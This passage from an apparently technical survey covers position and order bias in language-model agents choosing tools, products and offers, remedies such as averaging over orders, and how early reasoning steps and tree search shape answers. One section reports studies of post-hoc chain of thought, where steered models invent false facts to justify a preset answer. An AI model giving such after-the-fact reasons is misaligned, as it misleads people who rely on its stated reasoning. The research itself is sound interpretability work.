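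An explicit requirement in the request overrode the models' preference for the first-listed option. In another test, two email tools were the same except that only one could send copies. When the request didn't mention a copy, the models picked the first-listed tool in 81% to 100% of trials. When it did, all five models picked the tool that could send one in every valid trial, even when it was listed second.

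The position a model favours can change from one task to another. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) showed models two identical listings. GPT-5.4 mini and nano picked the first about 86% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 21% of the time. But in the order-placing test of Li, Qiao and Gao, the same Claude model always picked the first tool when the two differed only in name or description. A designer therefore can't measure a model's position bias on one task and use the same correction on every other.

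If the tools are interchangeable, their order doesn't affect the user, though it matters a great deal to the companies that provide them. Order harms the user when it leads the model to overlook a real difference between tools. In one of Wang's tests, one tool's description contained praise but also a numeric limit too small for the task, such as 5 search results when the user needed 15. GPT-5.4 nano favoured whichever tool came second by 71 points, so order often decided whether it picked the tool that could do the task. Listing the limits as separate fields, without the praise, reduced this gap to 20 points.

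In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), a shopping agent saw eight products in two rows of four and bought one. The researchers shuffled the products and randomly varied their prices, ratings and labels, then estimated how much each factor affected the choice. All three models tested favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the two middle ones. If Claude picked a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it would pick the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row.

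Moving a product up a row offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but a rise of only about 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Strong position effects remained when Allouah and colleagues replaced the web page with a plain text list, so the page layout wasn't the only cause. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top.

### Place in a list and time of arrival

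In the tests so far, the model saw every option before choosing. When offers arrive one at a time, an agent, like Simon's house seller, can accept one before seeing the rest.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market from Microsoft, tested the two situations separately. Agents acting for customers had instructions to meet all the customer's requirements at the lowest price. They searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid for one of the offers they received.

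To test the effect of list position, researchers reordered three identical businesses in search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Only the small Qwen3-4B had a strong bias, choosing the third position 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

Time of arrival had a far larger effect. Every model accepted the first offer it received in 60% to 100% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown almost no bias in the search list, was among those that reached 100% in some conditions. The agents often stopped early, paying before they had a second offer to compare.

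Accepting the first offer is harmless if all offers are equally good, but an agent can't know that without waiting for the others. This habit may help explain why, in the same market, the total benefit to customers fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning when the number of search results rose from 3 to 100. The researchers suspect that longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, which made a poor early offer more likely.

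Shuffling can't help an agent that never sees the later offers. A market could instead hold all offers until a deadline and deliver them together. The agent would then choose from a list, which is where the stronger models in this test did much better. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may wait for more offers before choosing.

### Possible causes

Training data is one likely source of position bias. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of a decision model that doesn't generate text, points out that its training program lists the options in their original order by default. If correct answers are more common in some positions, the model can learn to favour those positions. Examples in the prompt may have a similar effect. When Li and colleagues added five solved questions to the prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy gap between answer letters rose from 1.6 to 10.1 points.

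Later training could add to the bias. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports position bias in strong reward models and warns that training could pass it on to the language model.

The other main suspected cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other parts of the text as it processes each part. In most language models, attention covers only the preceding text, so the model processes the first option without any information about the later ones. Earlier theoretical work found that this biases models towards the start of the text.

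The options a model attends to most aren't always the ones it chooses. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave models up to 160 candidate answers. With 80 candidates, Llama-3.1-8B spread its attention fairly evenly and Phi-4-mini attended more to the later ones, yet both mostly chose early candidates. Extra candidates did much more harm than thousands of words of irrelevant text, so prompt length doesn't fully explain the harm.

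Lin and colleagues also inserted the correct answer at different points in the list. The later it appeared, the less often the model switched to it from the wrong answer it had favoured when the correct one was absent. They describe this behavioural pattern but don't claim to have found its cause.

### Averaging over orders

The most direct remedy is to ask the same question in several orders and average the probabilities for each option. Suppose a model chooses among tools X, Y and Z and strongly favours the first place:

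| Order shown | X | Y | Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | X |
| Y, Z, X | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | Y |
| Z, X, Y | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.55 | Z |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.25 | Y |

In each run, the model picks whichever tool is listed first. Each tool is listed first once, so averaging over the runs gives every tool the same advantage, and the average shows that the model gives Y the most support. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, describe a small model that answered A under all four rotations of a question, although its averaged probabilities favoured the correct option, with 0.38 against 0.24 for the runner-up.

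Averaging over four orders takes four runs of the model. Khan and colleagues found that this averaging raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B from 49.4% to 54.8%. To measure the remaining order-dependence, they compared the average over the four rotations of the original list with the average over the four rotations of the reversed list. The two averages disagreed on 19% of questions, compared with 42% for single orders.

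Averaging over all 24 orders would remove the remaining dependence, because every starting order would lead to the same average. This quickly becomes impractical as options are added, since five tools have 120 orders and the eight products in the shopping test have 40,320.

The extra runs can each read less data than an ordinary run. In simulations by Khan and colleagues, storing the model's parameters in 6 bits instead of 16 cut the data read per run by about 60% without lowering accuracy. Four such runs together read about 1.6 times as much data as one ordinary run and reached 55.9% accuracy.

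Ok and colleagues compared averaging with a cheaper method called prior correction. It estimates how much a model favours each letter regardless of content, using a small sample of questions in all rotations, and divides that preference out of every later answer. Their version of averaging multiplies the probabilities from an order and its reverse. The average results for tests with at least three options were:

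| Method | Runs per question | Accuracy gap between letters (points) | Questions whose answer changes | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 16.7 | | |
| Prior correction | 1, plus the sample | 9.6 | almost as many | +0.5 |
| Order and reverse | 2 | 8.2 | about a third fewer | +2.8 |
| Both | 2, plus the sample | 5.3 | about a third fewer | +2.9 |

The first two methods have similar effects on the accuracy gap, but prior correction barely affects how often a model changes its answer. Combining an order with its reverse makes answers more stable, partly by making wrong answers more consistent. The share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points, more than twice the gain in accuracy.

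### Other remedies

Showing the options in a random order takes almost no extra work and gives every provider or seller the same chance of a good position, but any single choice is as biased as before. Blankenstein and colleagues instead have a smaller model list the tools that can do the job, and a program then picks one of them at random. This reduced the positional bias of GPT-4.1 mini from 0.42 to 0.08 and required one extra model call.

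The smaller model almost never listed an unsuitable tool, but it missed about 11% of the suitable ones. The method also makes sense only if all suitable tools are about equally good. An agent that used it to choose between a 5-dollar bill and a 10-dollar bill would take the 5-dollar bill half the time.

Comparing two options in both orders takes two runs and shows whether order decides the result. When the two verdicts conflict, the test doesn't show which option is better, so it would have left between 24% and 53% of pairs undecided for the judges that compared summaries. Comparing every pair in a list of ten in both orders takes 90 runs. Order can change individual verdicts but have little effect on the overall ranking. In *JEV versus LLMs*, nearly 9% of verdicts changed with the order, but the scores from the two orders had a correlation of 0.982.

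Swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove a judge's other preferences, such as one for longer answers, because an answer keeps its length wherever it appears. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons alone can't separate a preference for presentation from a preference for quality.

For long lists, Lin and colleagues had the model choose within small groups and then among the winners. With 160 candidates, this raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on two tests. Combining answers from several shuffled lists raised it by about as much. Both methods require running the model more times.

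In tests by Allouah and colleagues, telling a shopping agent to ignore position made little difference. Asking for more reasoning seems to help most when there is a right answer to find. It works well on exam questions, but the models in *BiasBusters* reasoned briefly before each choice and were still biased. With long candidate lists, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy but did little to reduce the preference for early options.

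Changing the model could avoid the need for repeated runs. Developers can shuffle the options during training, reward the model for giving the same answer in every order, or edit the attention components responsible for the bias. Some designs encode the options as an unordered set, so order can't affect the result. These methods require access to the model's parameters or training, which companies that use a model over the internet usually don't have.

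## The order in which a language model builds and searches for a plan

A language model also creates its own order as it writes. It produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each new token depends on everything before it. The first step of a plan therefore becomes part of the input for the second. The model can later write that the first step was a mistake, but it normally can't erase it.

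Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, showed that a bad first step can make a Game of 24 puzzle impossible to solve. In this game, the player combines four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). A model that starts with 4 + 9 = 13 has 10, 13 and 13 left, which can't be combined to make 24. When GPT-4 worked through such puzzles step by step, about 60% of its attempts had already failed after the first step.

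### Changing the first step

A bad first step and a wrong answer could occur together just because the question is hard. To test whether the first step itself affects the answer, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, started a model's reasoning with its summary of its own correct solution to a competition maths problem, after removing the sentences that gave away the answer. In a second version, they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. They ended both versions with "Alternatively" to prompt the model to try something else.

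A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 94.8% of the problems with the correct opening and 28.5% with the altered one. Qwen3-8B solved 71.4% and 37.0%, respectively. The test is severe because the altered opening is a nearly complete solution with one wrong number, which is probably more convincing than a typical mistake.

Liao and colleagues also built a test of 53 questions, each with a flawed opening that a model had written. Most of the eight models scored 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points lower, or about two to six questions, when they had to continue from the flawed opening. The largest, Qwen3-235B, scored no lower. The test includes only openings that two DeepSeek models had failed to recover from, so an average mistake may do less harm.

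*ParaThinker* (2025) calls the same problem "tunnel vision". A 1.5-billion-parameter model that continued from flawed beginnings of up to 1,600 tokens reached the right answer less often as the beginnings got longer.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) found that, in a model's reasoning, sentences that set out a plan or express uncertainty influence the answer more than sentences that carry out a calculation. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that models often write the same idea again after a sentence is deleted, so deleting a sentence can understate its importance.

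### When the choice settles

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, measured when an agent settles on an action. The agent, a 20-billion-parameter model, had to collect a key in a small maze and unlock a door. The researchers cut off its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately. Its preferred move changed six times on average, then stayed the same, typically from about halfway through the reasoning.

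This kind of measurement can go wrong if the model always writes the most probable next token. Restarting such a model partway through its own text reproduces the same ending, so an unchanged answer doesn't show early commitment, as *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) points out. Okcu and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at the probability of each move.

The researchers also gave the agent reasoning it had written for a different decision. The agent then assigned an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move that went with the borrowed reasoning, and 13% to 17% to its original move. The first tenth of the borrowed text had about as much influence as the first nine tenths. Part of this effect may come from wrong facts, since the borrowed text could describe a different position in the maze.

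*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) finds that the steps after a model has settled on an answer seem to have no effect on its final answer. But new text can still change the choice. Okcu and colleagues added one sentence saying that the agent's second-favourite move was correct. The agent always switched if it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and it still switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time.

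### Giving up a good idea too soon

A model can also abandon a promising approach too early. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a response in which QwQ-32B-Preview began with an approach that could have solved the problem. It switched after 411 tokens, went through 24 other ideas in about 7,270 more tokens, and ended with a guess.

They estimate that over 70% of wrong responses contain at least one idea that would have led to the right answer, but this figure may be much too high. The language models that judged the ideas had seen the correct answer, and when tested for accuracy, these models approved about 18% of the bad ideas. If the errors were independent, there would be an 87% chance that the judges would wrongly approve at least one idea in a response with ten bad ones.

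Better evidence comes from making models switch ideas less often. Wang and colleagues lowered the scores of words such as "alternatively" for the first 600 tokens of each idea. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, this raised QwQ's accuracy from 38.3% to 44.1% and DeepSeek-R1's from 73.8% to 74.8%. Prompting DeepSeek-R1 to finish each idea didn't help.

Switching is sometimes right, as *SmartSwitch* (2025) notes. A model that has written 4 + 9 = 13 in the puzzle above needs to switch. But it is hard to tell whether an idea is bad or just unfinished. *SteadyThought* (2026) tries to train this judgement by rewarding models for staying with promising ideas while leaving them free to explore others.

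### Searching a tree of steps

A program can have the model write several possible next steps and search among them, instead of relying on a single sequence of text. In Yao and colleagues' method, GPT-4 proposes steps for the Game of 24 and rates each result three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program uses these ratings to decide where to continue.

Here is a small example with invented ratings. "Sure" counts as 2 points, "maybe" as 1 and "impossible" as 0, so each step can score up to 6:

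| First step | Numbers left | Can they make 24? | Good ratings | Faulty ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | yes | 6 | 3 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | yes | 5 | 2 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | no | 1 | 5 |
| 10 + 13 = 23 | 4, 9, 23 | no | 0 | 4 |

The faulty ratings could come from checking too few combinations. For 4, 4 and 10, the model might try 4 + 4 + 10 = 18 and 4 × 4 + 10 = 26, miss (10 − 4) × 4 = 24, and conclude that 24 is impossible.

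A full breadth-first search would keep all four first steps and extend each of them. Yao and colleagues keep only the best few at each level, which makes their version a beam search. If the program keeps two steps, it has both of the useful ones under the good ratings but only dead ends under the faulty ratings, and it cannot recover the discarded steps later. If it keeps three under the faulty ratings, it also keeps 13 − 9 = 4 and can still solve the puzzle.

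Depth-first search follows the highest-rated step as far as it can, then backs up and tries the next. With the faulty ratings, it wastes time on 4 + 9 and 10 + 13 before it reaches 13 − 9. If it also discards every step that scores 3 or less, it never tries 13 − 9.

Best-first search also starts with 4 + 9, and returns to 13 − 9 only when everything it has derived from the dead ends scores below 3. The early ratings would matter less in Monte Carlo tree search because it relies on finished calculations, and a program can check exactly whether those give 24.

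The order in which the model proposes steps can also matter. There are only seven possible scores, so two steps can easily tie for the last place in the beam. A program that breaks ties by list order then keeps whichever step the model wrote first.

GPT-4 solved 4% of 100 fairly hard puzzles when it made a single step-by-step attempt at each. With tree search, it solved 45% when the search kept one partial solution at each level and 74% when the search kept five.

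Yao and colleagues also found cases of faulty pruning in small crosswords. GPT-4 rated some correct partial solutions as impossible because it didn't recognise rare words such as "agend". Without pruning, the search found the correct solution to three puzzles that it couldn't solve with pruning. Pruning still helped overall, raising the share of correct words from 41.5% to 60%.

### Search compared with separate attempts

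Tree search looks much less impressive when the alternative is several complete attempts. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, compared search methods on 23 sets of maths problems. They used the same 7-billion-parameter model throughout, and a second model to score its steps. The average results were:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
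|---|---|
| Eight complete solutions, choosing the one with the best final score | 72.7 |
| Beam search, keeping four | 71.9 |
| Best of six candidates at each step | 71.6 |
| Majority vote among eight complete solutions | 71.4 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2 |
| Best-first search | 46.0 |

Neither beam search nor Monte Carlo tree search differed significantly from choosing among complete solutions, though both used more computation. The scores' correlation with correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. A search must rely on those early scores to decide which partial solutions to extend, while choosing among complete solutions uses only the final scores.

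The poor result for best-first search is surprising, because it did best in Ousherovitch and Tewari's comparison of Lean provers. One difference is that Lean rejects invalid steps and false proofs, so a prover can keep searching after a failure, whereas Cinquin and colleagues' best-first search stopped at the first complete solution it reached, even if that solution was wrong.

Larger searches can make the problem worse. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated independent attempts and counted a problem as solved if any of the final solutions was correct. Beam search solved more problems when each method produced one solution per problem, but fewer when each produced 32. On the hardest level of one maths test, one version of beam search went from 7.0 points ahead to 23.9 points behind, even though it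 generated eight candidates at each step for every one it kept.

Pruning errors, in which the program threw away a correct path, accounted for 77% to 89% of failures, depending on the model and the test. Solutions from the same beam often share their first steps, so one bad decision can ruin many of them.

Looking a few steps ahead doesn't necessarily help. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) argues that greedy search, beam search and shallow lookahead all rely on step-by-step scores, so they may still pass over a step that looks bad now but leads to a better result much later. The August 2026 survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* also treats the quality of the scoring model as central, and cites evidence that a larger search can give worse results when the scores are imperfect.

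Search sometimes solves more problems than separate attempts. In *Optimizing Prompt Sequences using Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Based Optimization* (2025), Monte Carlo tree search solved 82 of 100 problems in three tries and separate attempts solved 78, a difference that could easily be chance. These comparisons mostly involve small models, and a more reliable scorer could change the result.

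### Reasons written after the answer

A model may lean towards an answer before it has written any reasons. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave yes-or-no questions to five models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict each answer from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. Given one question that the model went on to answer "yes" and one that it answered "no", the probe could in most cases tell them apart more than 90% of the time. It did worse, at 69% to 88%, on logical deduction, the task where writing out the reasoning generally helped the models most.

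They then pushed the models' internal activity towards the opposite answer, which often changed the final answer. Some models invented facts to support the new answer. One wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi was a basketball player. In other cases, the model stated true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

The written reasoning still had some influence. When Cox and colleagues replaced it with misleading reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers on a task about spotting anachronisms. But replacing it with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

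Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found similar early leanings in two small reasoning models deciding whether to use a tool. Steering the models' internal activity changed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and test. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music, but after steering it reasoned that the right action was to set the volume to 100.

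Whether a model settles on an answer early depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On questions that mainly require recall, probes could predict the answer long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the predictions improved more gradually as the models reasoned, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the predicted answer also shifted, so they seem to reflect real changes in the model's reasoning.

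Early confidence may be a sign of flawed reasoning. On a test of common sense, *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found 2.8 times as many logical flaws in responses where the model was confident from the start. On three other tests, the ratio was only 1.1 to 1.3. The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the model's reasoning.

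### How far this resembles a spurious proof

When a model leans towards an answer and then writes reasons for it, the answer influences those reasons, just as the conclusion influences its own support in the five-and-ten problem. A reader who treats the reasons as independent evidence will overestimate how well supported the answer is.

But a spurious proof is valid, and its conclusion is true. When Cox and colleagues pushed models towards wrong answers, the models gave reasons with false premises or faulty logic, which a careful reader could find. An agent makes "A()=10 implies U()=0" true by taking the 5, but a model can't make Messi a basketball player by answering "yes".

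The model's leaning toward an answer comes from its training and the prompt, and the experimenters can strengthen or reverse it. Löb's theorem isn't involved, because the leaning doesn't come from a proof that the model will give a particular answer, and the model doesn't have to reason about its own choice.

A plan that includes predictions about the planner would be a closer match. Suppose a model writes "I won't get round to testing the second design", rates that design as useless because it will remain untested, and so never tests it. The prediction would be self-fulfilling because the model acted on it, though it would be stated in ordinary language and not formally proved. None of these experiments tested for this.

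### Separate samples, backtracking and outside checks

Separate attempts limit the damage from a bad first step because each one starts from the beginning. On AIME 2024, Wang and colleagues found that a majority vote among eight responses raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.8%. Adding the penalty for switching ideas raised it to 82.2%. Taking the shortest of the eight responses did about as well, at 82.6%, because wrong responses tend to be longer.

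Finishing every attempt takes a lot of computation. Liao and colleagues had models write the first 512 tokens of 64 solutions, scored these openings with another model, and had only the 16 highest-scoring ones finished. A majority vote among the 16 was about as accurate as one among all 64, and this procedure used less than 30% as many tokens as finishing all 64.

Sampling more lines of reasoning helps only if they differ. *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* (2026) examined a model trained to write several lines of reasoning in parallel and found that the lines were mostly paraphrases of one another. It proposed penalising lines that begin alike, because the early steps set the strategy.

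Backtracking helps when a search can discover that it has gone wrong. When Yao and colleagues tested a program on crosswords, its share of correct words fell from 60% to 20% if it could overwrite words but not return to an earlier state. Yu and colleagues made pruning less strict by choosing candidates partly at random, favoring those with higher scores. As a result, the share of steps at which a correct path survived rose by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points.

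Training can also discourage early commitment. Gai and colleagues rewarded models whose confidence grew gradually as they reasoned. On hard arithmetic puzzles, accuracy was 42 points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

An exact outside check can make much better use of the same samples. In the Game of 24, a majority vote among 100 attempts solved only 9% of the puzzles. A program that checks the arithmetic would have solved 49%, because at least one attempt was correct for that share of the puzzles. In the comparison by Cinquin and colleagues, a perfect checker would have raised accuracy with eight complete solutions from 72.7% to 79.8%. When no exact check exists, a model can check its own samples, and *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) recommends this as a baseline that any more elaborate search should beat.

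Checking a plan can be easier than making one. In three cases, Okcu and colleagues' agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but moved that way anyway. A program with a map of the maze could reject such a move immediately. But it would have to search for a route itself to tell whether a permitted move leads towards the key.
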